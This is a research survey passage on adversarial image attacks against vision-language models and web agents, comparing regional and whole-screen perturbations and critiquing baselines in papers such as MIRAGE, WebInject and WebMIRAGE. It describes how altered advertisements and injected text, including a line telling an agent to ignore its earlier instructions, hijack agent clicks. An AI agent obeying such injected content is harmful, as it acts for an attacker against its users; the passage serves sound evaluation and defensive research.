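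The choice of whole-image attack matters too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked for the 20 most suspicious, although all 40 were altered. Participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them. The same regional attack could be harder to spot than the first of these attacks but easier to spot than the last two.

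A direct test would show people regional and whole-image attacks on the same photographs, mixed with clean pictures. The budgets would be set so that both attacks have the same success rate. People would judge one picture at a time, since a real observer rarely has the original. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used this format for noise of different amplitudes, with 330 participants who each judged 50 pictures. The clean pictures are needed to show how often people flag a picture that hasn't been altered. If people flag 40% of altered pictures and 38% of clean ones, they can barely tell them apart, but if they flag only 5% of clean ones, the attack is often visible.

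In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain how to run such a test soundly. They check participants' colour vision, understanding of the task and attention, and calculate in advance how many people they need. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so an attack passes only if the study shows that the average rating of its pictures is within 0.2 points of the average for clean ones. With 346 participants, they tested six attacks that alter colours or use image generators, and none passed.

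To separate the effect of a region's size from that of its position, a study would need to test regions of several sizes, each placed at the centre, at the edge and over texture. It would also need to vary the instructions given to viewers, because someone scrolling past a picture is less likely to notice a change than someone told to look for one. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% detection rate from a 40% one, it would need about 350 independent judgements for each attack, and more if each person judges many pictures.

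## Why does a restricted attack sometimes beat a whole-image one?

At the same amplitude limit, the best possible whole-image attack succeeds at least as often as the best possible regional one, yet in some published tables a restricted attack scores higher. The restricted attack may have had an advantage unrelated to its region, or the whole-image search may have missed changes it was allowed to make. The researchers may also have tested both attacks on a different model from the one that guided the search.

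### An advertisement against the whole screen

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker much like the advertiser described earlier, with full access to the model behind the web agent. The attacker's advertisement or product picture measured about 300 by 300 pixels in a 720p screenshot. If the screenshot was 1,280 pixels wide, the picture covered just under 10% of it.

The tests used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of real web pages and user requests. In each, the attacker wanted a particular wrong action, such as a click on a button in the advertisement. Most of the tests used SeeAct, an agent that works in two stages. The model first describes the next action and then matches that description to an element of the page. An attack passed the first stage if the description was close enough in meaning to the attacker's sentence, or if it named the right action and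 element. It passed the second stage only if the agent chose exactly that action and element.

With the LLaVA model, MIRAGE passed the first stage on 95.7% of tasks. WebInject, a full-screen attack that Dai and colleagues reproduced for comparison, passed it on 79.1%. The two attacks also differed in ways other than the region.

| | MIRAGE | WebInject as reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed region | A picture covering about 10% of the screen | The whole screen |
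| Type of change | A regenerated picture with added noise | Noise |
| Amplitude limit | 16/255 for the noise, none for the regenerated picture | Not given |
| Search | Guided image generation, plus noise steps of fixed size | Gradient steps of unstated size |
| Iterations | About 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Code | The researchers' own | Rewritten without the original code, and without the part that handles several monitors |

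The regenerated picture comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. MIRAGE starts from a compressed copy of the original picture, adds a moderate amount of noise and has the generator rebuild it in 30 steps. At each step, MIRAGE nudges the picture to make the agent's model more likely to write the attacker's sentence. The result still resembles the original because the generator starts from a partly noisy copy rather than pure noise. MIRAGE also adds ordinary adversarial noise of up to 16/255, but only to the darkest 30% of pixels, where people are less likely to notice it.

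MIRAGE doesn't limit the amplitude of changes in the regenerated picture, so it is closer to a patch attack than to regional noise. The containment argument therefore doesn't determine whether MIRAGE or full-screen noise should succeed more often.

Dai and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. The model cuts the screenshot into small squares and gives each one a score s. The weight of square i is then

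exp(sᵢ) ÷ (the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all squares).

The weights add up to 1, so higher scores in one region take weight away from the rest of the page. If a region contains a tenth of the squares and each scores 4.4 higher than the squares elsewhere, the region receives 90% of the weight.

This could explain why a small region is enough to control the agent, but not why it would work better than the whole screen. An attacker who can change the whole screen, with the same amplitude limit on every pixel, could raise the same scores and also lower the scores of everything else.

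### Separating the method from the region

When Dai and colleagues removed MIRAGE's image generator, leaving only the noise on the darkest pixels, success fell to 73.6%, below the full-screen attack's 79.1%. In another version, they kept the generator and allowed noise on every pixel of the advertisement, which raised success to 97.4%. The table lists these results by method and region.

| Method | Inside the advertisement | Whole screen |
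|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 73.6% with noise on the darkest 30% of pixels; **not tested** with noise on all pixels | 79.1% (reproduced WebInject) |
| Image generation and noise | 95.7% with noise on the darkest 30% of pixels; 97.4% with noise on all pixels | **Not tested** |

Image generation added 22.1 percentage points when noise was allowed on the same pixels. Noise confined to the advertisement did 5.5 points worse than noise over the whole screen. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives MIRAGE's 16.6-point lead over whole-screen noise, so the lead came from the method, and the smaller region probably reduced it.

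We can't tell from the table why image generation helped so much, because removing the generator also limited the attacker to changing pixels by at most 16/255. Dai and colleagues could have separated the two effects by testing ordinary noise inside the advertisement with no amplitude limit.

The comparison between the two noise attacks is also imperfect because they used different algorithms and perhaps different limits. Even so, the 5.5-point gap looks too small. The darkest 30% of the advertisement makes up at most 3% of the screen, so the full-screen attack could change about 34 times as many pixels, yet it succeeded on only about nine more of the 163 tasks. The advertisement may matter more to the agent than an average part of the page, especially when it contains the button that the attacker wants clicked. But if the full-screen attack also had a limit of 16/255, it could have made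 every change that worked inside the advertisement, and many others.

Dai and colleagues could settle much of this by running MIRAGE's own noise algorithm over the whole screen at 16/255, starting from the noise it had already found for the advertisement. The full-screen attack would then begin with all of the regional attack's successes.

MIRAGE has other advantages that don't depend on this comparison. An advertiser could carry it out, and people found it harder to spot. Thirty participants saw pairs of attacked pages and, in 55 of 60 comparisons, chose the one with full-screen noise as the page that looked malicious. However, the strength of that noise is unknown, and the test included no clean pages.

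### WebInject in its own paper

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack now known as WebInject. The attacker owns or has broken into a website and can alter its code. The attack uses 2,500 iterations of PGD to compute noise of up to 16/255, which it adds to the page.

Wang and colleagues put much of their work into handling the colour differences between a web page and its screenshot, which MIRAGE does not address. The computer adjusts the page's colours to suit the monitor, and gradients can't pass through that adjustment. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate it and computed the gradients through the network instead.

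Five models were tested on 212 real pages and 500 generated ones. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote the exact action the attacker wanted, normally a click at a randomly chosen point. Average success rates ranged from 96.3% to 97.5%. Three of the models also appear in the MIRAGE paper, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | WebInject, original | WebInject, reproduced: first stage | WebInject, reproduced: second stage | MIRAGE: first stage | MIRAGE: second stage |
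|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 96.3% | 81.6% | 17.2% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.0% | 59.5% | 41.7% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 97.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% | 95.0% | 70.2% |

The reproduction didn't have to match the original figures, because the tasks were different. A click at a point is a short answer, while SeeAct's model has to write a sentence and then choose an element. But a fall from 97.2% to 34.4% on the same model is large for an attack that had full access to the model and twice as many iterations. If WebInject could also reach 97% on the Mind2Web tasks, MIRAGE would have almost no lead in the first stage.

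The missing monitor component is unlikely to be the reason. Wang and colleagues also used a single monitor in their main experiments, and success fell slightly when they added more. They attribute the fall to a smaller region, since the noise has to stay within the area that all the monitors can show. For example, a 24-inch iMac and a 15-inch MacBook Air share less than half of the iMac's pixels. But the same noise also has to work on every monitor, which could lower success even if the region stayed the same.

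Leaving out the monitors may instead have favoured MIRAGE. Dai and colleagues tested every attack at one fixed resolution and acknowledge that MIRAGE does worse when the agent uses a different one. WebInject was designed to handle different resolutions.

Results on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a browser, are a stronger sign that something went wrong. With the agent running on the same Qwen2.5-VL model, the reproduced WebInject succeeded 25.8% of the time and MIRAGE 98.5%. Plain text in the advertisement telling the agent what to do also beat the reproduced WebInject, succeeding 30.7% of the time, or 44.2% when it also told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

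Readable text usually needs pixel changes larger than 16/255, so whole-image noise held to that limit usually can't reproduce it, and a text attack can succeed more often. But Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on the same model, with 97.0% for WebInject and about 10% for each of the two kinds of text. On OpenClaw, full-screen noise optimized over thousands of gradient steps succeeded 25.8% of the time, hardly better than the 25.2% for an ordinary pop-up window. The optimization may have stalled, or OpenClaw may have processed the screenshot differently from how the optimization modeled it. Either problem would make 25.8% a poor estimate of what full-screen noise can do.

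### Equal budgets with unequal goals

WebMIRAGE, the attack on web agents by Han and colleagues, is separate from MIRAGE. They left WebInject out of their comparison because it needs control of the whole page, while their attacker controls one picture. Every noise attack they compared had the same limit of 16/255 on the same picture.

On 2,250 tasks, WebMIRAGE had an average success rate of 91.9% across four agent configurations. The strongest baseline, Chameleon, succeeded 17.4% of the time. The two attacks targeted different outputs, which may explain this gap. Neither the region nor the amplitude limit can explain it.

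The agents in these tests label the items on a page, and the model answers with a label, such as "click 3". If the site reorders its items, the label on the attacker's picture may change from 3 to 5. During its search, WebMIRAGE recomposes the page many times and updates the target label each time. Han and colleagues gave Chameleon one fixed label, taken from the attacker's item on a reference page. Whenever the label changed, even a perfect Chameleon attack would make the agent click the wrong item.

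Chameleon's original goal did not have this problem, because a single web address is the right target however the page is arranged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the attack to send an agent to one such address in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. They also allowed noise of up to 32/255, twice the limit in the later comparison. Their average success rates ranged from 16.6% to 50.1% across four models.

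Two of those models appear in both papers. On Qwen2-VL, Chameleon scored 16.6% in its own paper and about 17.5% as a baseline with SeeAct. On LLaVA-1.5, its score fell from 50.1% to about 17.4%. Because the goal, the limit and the pages all changed, these figures don't show how much the fixed label lowered Chameleon's scores.

Part of the gap comes from how much of the model's answer each attack targets, as another experiment by Han and colleagues shows. An agent's program uses only the few tokens of the answer that specify the click. WebMIRAGE analyses the program's code to find those tokens and targets only them, which cuts the target from 88 tokens to about 10 on average. When Han and colleagues made WebMIRAGE target the whole answer, as Chameleon does, its success rate dropped from 91.9% to 70.4%.

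That leaves a gap of 53 percentage points between Chameleon and the weakened WebMIRAGE. The fixed label may explain much of it, but the attacks also differed in how they varied the page during the search, and Chameleon used an extra term to draw the model's attention to the picture. The main results come from page arrangements the search had covered. On new arrangements of retail pages, Chameleon's success against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 17.8% to 7.1%, while WebMIRAGE's fell only from 92.5% to 90.7%.

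A second baseline, VWA-Adv, also had a mismatched goal. It is designed to change how the model describes or reasons about a picture, but Han and colleagues counted only clicks. It scored between 8.9% and 15.6%. Their results are good evidence that an attack on an agent should target the agent's action, but weaker evidence about how well the older attacks could do if fully adapted to the same goal.

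Low scores for older attacks are common in this literature, as the next table shows.

| Attack | Success in its own paper | Success as a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious image patches | 75% to 100% on new requests and screenshots | 5.8% to 11.1% in the Chameleon paper |
| WebInject | 96.3% to 97.5% | 25.8% to 81.6% in the MIRAGE paper |
| Chameleon | 16.6% to 50.1% | 16.6% to 18.4% in the WebMIRAGE paper |

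Some of these drops in score are real findings. Zhang and colleagues moved the attacker's picture around the page and replaced nearly everything near it, and an attack fitted to 12 screenshots can't be expected to work after those changes. Wang and colleagues found that noise computed directly on screenshots never succeeded once it passed through a monitor's colour adjustment. A low baseline score can mean that an attack depends on favourable conditions, but it can also come from an unsuitable target or a poor reimplementation of the algorithm.

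### Measuring the quality of a search

*AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, introduced a way to measure how much an attack loses by searching poorly. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, including both forward passes, which produce an answer, and backward passes, which produce a gradient.

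For each image, the smallest successful change that each attack found was recorded. The pooled result is the smallest of these, and it serves as an estimate of the best possible attack because nobody knows the true minimum.

The score compares two curves that show how the classifier's accuracy falls as the perturbation limit rises. Let ρ be the accuracy on unaltered images, and let ε₀ be the limit at which the pooled attack reduces accuracy to zero. The area under an attack's curve from zero to ε₀ is S, and the area under the pooled curve is S*. The attack's local optimality is

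(ρ × ε₀ − S) ÷ (ρ × ε₀ − S*).

An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. In the following invented example, the classifier labels all four unaltered images correctly.

| Image | Smallest change found by any attack | Smallest change found by the tested attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | None up to 4 |

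Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under each curve equals the average smallest change, with a failure counted as 4. The area is 2.5 for the pooled attack and 3 for the tested one, so the local optimality is (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2.5), or 67%. A success rate at one limit might not show the difference. At a limit of 1, both attacks succeed on one image in four, but at a limit of 2, the pooled attack succeeds on twice as many images as the tested one.

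Cinà and colleagues averaged this score over several classifiers and found that two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. The ART version restarted the search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes.

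A reimplementation of an attack can outperform the original code. On ImageNet, under an L∞ limit, APGD scored 39.1% with its original code and 97% with the AdvLib library's version. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different loss functions. This 58-point gap is more than three times MIRAGE's lead over the reproduced WebInject, though the two figures are on different scales. Readers of a new attack's results can't assume that a baseline is strong from its name alone.

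Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Dai and colleagues had no original code for WebInject, but they could have tested their version on short click commands, as in the original paper, to see whether it came near 97%.

AttackBench also points to a possible weakness in WebInject. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise make the step length independent of the gradient's size. WebInject, as published, multiplies the raw gradient by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the noise, so its steps become very small when the gradient is small. The gradient's size can change with the model, the screenshot and the length of the target text. MIRAGE uses only the gradient's sign, so its noise always moves in steps of 2/255. If the reproduced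 WebInject kept the 0.3 setting, it may have been badly tuned for the new tasks, but the MIRAGE paper doesn't report the setting.

Differences in search quality can reverse a ranking. Suppose a successful regional change exists for 80% of images and a successful whole-image change exists for all of them. If the regional search finds 95% of its possible successes and the whole-image search finds 70%, the regional attack succeeds on 76% of images and the whole-image attack on 70%.

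AttackBench covers only untargeted, whole-image attacks on classifiers, but its method of pooling results would also expose cases where a restricted attack beats a whole-image one. If the pool for the whole-image budget included the regional attack's successes, the whole-image attack would score below 1 wherever the regional attack had found a smaller change that it missed.

### Masks that save queries

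A smaller region can make the search easier, depending on the attacker's access to the model. With full access, one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so searching the whole image takes no more passes per step than searching one region. An attacker who can only submit images has to learn by trial and error, so the number of pixel values to search matters a great deal.

Suppose the attacker tries small random changes of a fixed L2 length. In a space of d values, a typical random direction achieves a share of roughly 1/√d of what the best direction would. If the attacker changes only m of the values, and these hold a share s of the gradient's squared length, the typical gain is proportional to √(s/m) instead. The mask therefore multiplies the progress from each attempt by

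√(s × d ÷ m).

Restricting an attack to one region saves queries only if that region matters more than average. For a region with 5% of the image's values, each attempt is about 2.8 times as effective as a whole-image attempt if the region has 40% of the squared gradient, but less than half as effective if it has only 1%.

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) tested a mask of this kind on an ImageNet classifier that returned only its top label. It built on the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already has the attacker's chosen label and moves step by step towards the original photograph. The attack keeps a step only if the classifier still gives the chosen label, and it succeeds once the L2 distance to the original falls below a threshold.

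At each step, the mask weights each pixel by how much the current picture still differs from the original there. Pixels that already match change little or not at all, because the attacker would have to undo the change later. Brunner and colleagues combined the mask with gradients from a substitute model and replaced ordinary random noise with smoother, low-frequency patterns. The table shows success rates on 1,000 images after 15,000 queries.

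| Search | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 33% | 44% |
| Smooth noise | 57% | 80% |
| Ordinary noise and substitute gradients | 38% | 49% |
| Smooth noise and substitute gradients | 60% | 85% |

The mask helped in every combination. With smooth noise, it also cut the median number of queries needed for success from 10,826 to 5,485.

The attacker could change any pixel throughout, and the mask moved as the picture changed. The mask guided the search without shrinking the set of allowed changes, so this attacker was not restricted. A whole-image attacker with the same number of queries could use the same mask. If a regional attack wins only by using fewer queries, the whole-image attack lost because it searched poorly, not because it was allowed to change more pixels. The difference can still matter in practice when the query limit is small, because an attacker who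 doesn't know where to look may run out of attempts.

### Attacks computed on another model

In a transfer attack, a regional change can beat a whole-image one even if the attacker finds the best possible change of each kind. The attacker computes both on a source model, where the best whole-image change is at least as effective as the best regional one, but it may be less effective on the target model.

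In a linear example with four pixels, the attacker can change each pixel by 1 and wants to raise the score as much as possible.

| Model | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the source model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights in the target model | 2 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

All the source model's weights are positive, so the whole-image attacker raises every pixel by 1. This raises the source model's score by 6 but lowers the target's score by 1. An attacker who can change only the first two pixels raises the score by 4 on both models. The whole-image attacker could have made the same change, but had no reason, based on the source model, to expect it to transfer better.

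If the target's last two weights were both 1, the whole-image change would beat the restricted one on both models. A mask therefore helps if the models disagree on the pixels it excludes, and hurts if they agree.

Experiments have found effects in both directions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (2023) argues that attacks transfer poorly when they rely too much on regions that matter only to the source model. The method searches for those regions and masks them in the source model's input when computing the gradient. Combined with existing methods and several source models, it succeeded 93.01% of the time on average against seven defences. This result supports the explanation based on disagreement between models. It does not show that an attacker confined to one region would do better, because the mask limits only the source model's input, not which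 pixels the attacker may change.

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports the opposite effect when a mask limited the changes themselves to the main object. The mask made the altered pictures look more natural but greatly reduced transfer success. The researchers suggest that classifiers use the background as well as the main object, so an attack that leaves the background alone gives up useful changes.

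The transfer experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they kept only images on which the whole-image attack had already transferred.

Attacks on web agents seem to transfer much better between closely related models. Han and colleagues computed attacks on one model and tested them unchanged on others. The attacks succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on close relatives, such as a newer version of the same model, but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. Even when the unrelated models didn't click the attacker's item, the attack made them more likely to click it than the unaltered picture did. Zhang and colleagues found some transfer among three related models and none to or from LLaVA-1.5, which belongs to a different family.

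Those two studies used only restricted attacks. Dai and colleagues also tested full-screen noise, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose the exact action and element. MIRAGE succeeded on an average of 10.5% of tasks across six pairs of models, compared with 4.1% for the reproduced WebInject. The transfer exception might contribute to this lead, but the comparison has the same problems as before, since image generation, amplitude and the quality of the reproduction all differed.

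Plain text in the advertisement did almost as well, averaging 8.9%, although it needs no source model. Against GPT-5.4, a commercial model, the text succeeded 13.5% of the time and MIRAGE 8.4%.

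## Which baselines does a fair comparison need?

Plain text in an advertisement succeeded against GPT-5.4 more often than MIRAGE's altered picture did. We know this only because Dai and colleagues included text among their baselines, the attacks that researchers run for comparison with their own. The baselines a study needs depend on what the researchers want to show. A whole-image attack is a useful baseline for some purposes and a misleading one for others.

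### For and against a whole-image baseline

A fair comparison needs a whole-image attack with the same amplitude limit, because the regional success rate alone can't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one attacked through a small region. Suppose regional noise fools a model on 40% of images. If whole-image noise fools it on 45%, the model resists faint noise fairly well wherever the noise falls, and restricting the noise to a region lowers the attacker's success rate only slightly. If whole-image noise fools it on every image, the model is fragile and the small region is the main limit on the attacker.

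A whole-image run can also reveal a faulty search. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a model appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. One example is a regional attack that outscores a whole-image attack at the same limit. If the two attacks share code, the regional attack's score may be too low as well.

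Much of the earlier literature reports whole-image noise at a few standard limits, so running the same attack also lets readers check that the model and code behave as expected before they trust an unfamiliar regional result.

The main objection to a whole-image baseline is that the attacker often can't carry out a whole-image attack. An advertiser, for example, controls only one slot on the screen, so the success rate of whole-screen noise doesn't measure how often the advertiser would succeed. A hurried reader may still mistake that higher rate for the actual risk.

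A weak whole-image attack is also easy to beat. Researchers who propose a regional attack have much more reason to tune it than to tune the baseline. If their attack beats a whole-image attack at equal amplitude with a tenth of the pixels, that mostly shows that the whole-image search went wrong, even though it looks like progress. Carlini and colleagues advise against large tables of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence, and recommend a shorter list of diverse, carefully tuned ones.

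Both objections are strongest when a paper presents the whole-image attack as a rival method. Most of its benefits remain if the paper instead labels it a reference ceiling, a result that indicates what an attack can achieve when it can change the whole image. The whole-image attack still needs careful tuning, because a poorly tuned one would understate how much the restriction weakens an attack.

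### The threat model a defence states

Carlini and colleagues say that an attack on a published defence must stay within the defence's stated threat model. In their example, a defence is meant to resist changes with an L2 length of up to 1.5, and someone defeats it with changes whose L∞ size is below 0.1. Such changes can far exceed the L2 limit, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an L2 length of about 5.5. They consider the attack useful research because it shows that the defence may have limited value in practice, but it doesn't disprove the original claim.

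If a defence is meant to resist noise of up to 8/255 anywhere in the image, regional noise at 8/255 is a fair test because the stated threat model includes it, but a patch with no amplitude limit is not a fair test. If a defence is meant to resist patches covering up to 2% of the image, neither whole-image noise nor a 5% patch can refute the claim, but faint noise confined to a permitted 2% patch can.

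A defence could satisfy this rule with a threat model that fits no real attacker, so Carlini and colleagues also ask for any defence proposed for security reasons to model a realistic adversary.

### Attackers with easier options

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences fail to do this. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add only a change with a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues looked for, but did not find, a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original.

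An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle. Altering the sign so that the car misreads it, a common motivating example, takes effort and expertise and may not fool the car's actual system. Similarly, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can avoid automatic detection by cropping the video or adding a large border, which viewers will tolerate.

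An advertiser's attack is what Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious attack, in which the input only has to look like a real one. The advertisement must pass for an ordinary one, but the advertiser can start from any picture, and nobody has an original to compare the result with. Keeping ε small is one way to make the picture look ordinary, but a study that allows only small changes leaves out many other ways.

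Gilmer and colleagues also tested how much a norm limit can miss. They used an MNIST classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken with L∞ noise of up to 0.3. They left each digit and a narrow margin around it unchanged and altered the background without an amplitude limit, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without access to the model's weights, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

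The simplest baseline is the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes a mistake anyway. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack more successful.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, adds that research on small changes can still be useful basic science. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. This argument supports testing whole-image noise when the realistic attacker has at least as much freedom. It gives little reason to do so when the attacker is an advertiser who controls only a tenth of the screen, because an agent could fail against whole-screen noise and still resist everything the advertiser can do.

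### Matching baselines to claims

The table gives the comparison that each of four common claims requires.

| Claim | Baseline | What must stay equal |
|---|---|---|
| The new algorithm searches better | The old algorithm in the same region | Amplitude, goal, knowledge and computing effort |
| The region is well chosen | The same algorithm in random and rival regions | Area and everything in the row above |
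| The attack is a real danger | Every other attack open to the same attacker | The attacker's goal and access |
| The restriction costs the attacker little (or a lot) | The same algorithm on the whole image, as a reference ceiling | Everything except the region |

Shirian and Vadaei show how to support the first claim. They adapted three existing attacks to the limits they set for their own, but kept each attack's characteristic loss or search procedure. Their method needs one extra backward pass to find the sensitive pixels, which could have given it an unfair advantage. When they removed one of its 50 search steps to compensate, its success rates stayed the same. They also report that a specialised L1 attack, adapted to the task, remained stronger than theirs in a separate comparison. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that guidance improves the matched attacks, but not the claim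 that their method is the best available.

Two attacks with the same limit on changes to the image may change it by different amounts. Pairing attacks by how much they actually changed the image, as Shirian and colleagues did, matters for claims about the size or shape of the changes. For a claim about success alone, equal limits are enough, since both attackers were allowed to make changes up to the limit.

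The second claim needs a control for position. Shirian and Vadaei guide their attack with a map of the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer. They also tested the attack without a map, with the map's values shuffled, and with the map inverted to favour the least sensitive pixels.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
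| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Real | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

On ImageNet, the real map raised success by 12.8 percentage points, but the shuffled map raised it by 5.2 points without any information about the classifier. Only the other 7.6 points are evidence that the map identifies useful places. On CIFAR-10, even the inverted map helped. These maps guide the search without forbidding any pixels, but a study of masks needs the same kind of control, using random masks of equal area.

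*Phantom* (2026) adds noise to photographs to protect them from face-swapping software. It compares noise in a box around the whole face, outside the face, and in selected parts of the face. The selected parts gave the best balance between protection and image quality when the mask limited the search for the noise, but a worse balance when the mask only cropped the finished noise. Because the box is larger than the selected parts, comparing those two regions can't separate the effect of position from the effect of area.

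If the claim is that an attack is dangerous, the baselines should include crude visible changes that the attacker could also make. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers small parts of a picture with thin coloured bars that look like scratches. The attacker sees only the classifier's scores. The algorithm tries 25 random bars at a time and keeps the best one. Once the bars cover enough of the picture, it replaces them one by one. For a nominal area of 1%, each bar is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so about 21 bars without overlap would cover that share of a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

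The next table compares the bars with two more elaborate attacks at the same nominal area. IMPACT evolves irregular patches made of several pieces, and Patch-RS is the square-patch version of Sparse-RS. Each attack was untargeted and could use up to 10,000 queries.

| Classifier | Bars | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8% | 88.4% | 86.2% |

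An attacker who doesn't mind leaving visible marks can therefore do very well with simple ones. The results are weaker evidence that the search algorithm is better. Equal area doesn't give the attackers equal freedom, because the bars can be scattered over the picture while Patch-RS must use one solid square. The algorithm also stops adding bars when the average coverage of a batch reaches the threshold, so individual pictures may exceed 1%. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 at a nominal 2%, the bars did worse than IMPACT, succeeding 43.0% of the time compared with 57.8%.

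Reddy and Gujral had the right design for the fourth claim, because they used the whole-image rates in their series of shrinking masks as upper reference points.

### One study, four claims

In this invented example, a research team attacks a web agent on 200 tasks. Every page has several advertising slots that each cover 10% of the screen, and the attacker can buy any one of them. The team has a new search algorithm and a new rule for choosing the slot. The attacker has full access to the model, all noise is limited to 16/255, and an attack succeeds if the agent clicks the advertisement.

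| Attack | Where | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary advertisement) | Chosen slot | 8 | 4% |
| New algorithm | Chosen slot | 124 | 62% |
| PGD | Chosen slot | 110 | 55% |
| New algorithm | Random slot | 96 | 48% |
| New algorithm | Slot nearest the middle of the page | 120 | 60% |
| Readable text | Chosen slot | 140 | 70% |
| New algorithm | Whole screen | 182 | 91% |
| PGD, poorly tuned | Whole screen | 116 | 58% |

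The team judges the new algorithm by comparing its 62% with the 55% that PGD achieved in the same slot. Suppose the new algorithm alone succeeds on 24 tasks and PGD alone succeeds on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in forty. The new algorithm is probably better, provided PGD was carefully tuned and given the same amount of computation.

At equal amplitude, the 58% for PGD over the whole screen is only evidence that the whole-screen search was poor. Comparing it with the team's 62% would not have justified a claim to have beaten a whole-screen attack with a tenth of the pixels.

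The rule for choosing a slot beats random choice by 14 points, which suggests that position matters. It beats the simple rule of taking the slot nearest the middle by only four tasks out of 200. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer the new rule to the simple one, especially if the team developed the new rule on the same pages.

Readable text succeeds more often than any noise in the slot, so the new attack isn't this attacker's best single option, but it may still add to the danger. If text and noise both succeed on 98 tasks, at least one of them succeeds on 124 + 140 − 98 = 166 tasks, or 83%. An attacker with full access can try both on the model in advance and use whichever works. If the website rejects advertisements that contain instructions, the attacker can't use text, and the relevant figure is the 62% success rate for noise.

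Restricting the attack lowers the result by 29 points, from 91% to 62%. Neither search is perfect, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. In the published table, the 91% belongs under a separate heading as a reference ceiling, because no advertiser could achieve it by altering the whole image.

### How benchmarks group attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks classifiers on separate leaderboards for L∞ noise, L2 noise and common image corruptions. For CIFAR-10, the limits are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit, while the L2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit.

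For each kind of noise, Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on, and the final score combines their successes, so one poor search is less likely to distort a ranking. The corruption leaderboard uses no attacks and reports average accuracy over types and strengths of corruption. None of the leaderboards restricts attacks to part of the image.

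Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, are harder to benchmark because an attack can hide an object, mislabel it or invent one. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) exclude patches. They reason that a patch is visible by design and should be judged by its size, shape or realism, which norms and LPIPS don't measure in the same way. This is a sound reason to keep unlimited patches out of a table of faint-noise attacks, but in their survey they also class some imperceptible local attacks as patches. Those attacks are regional noise, which the benchmark's measures could handle.

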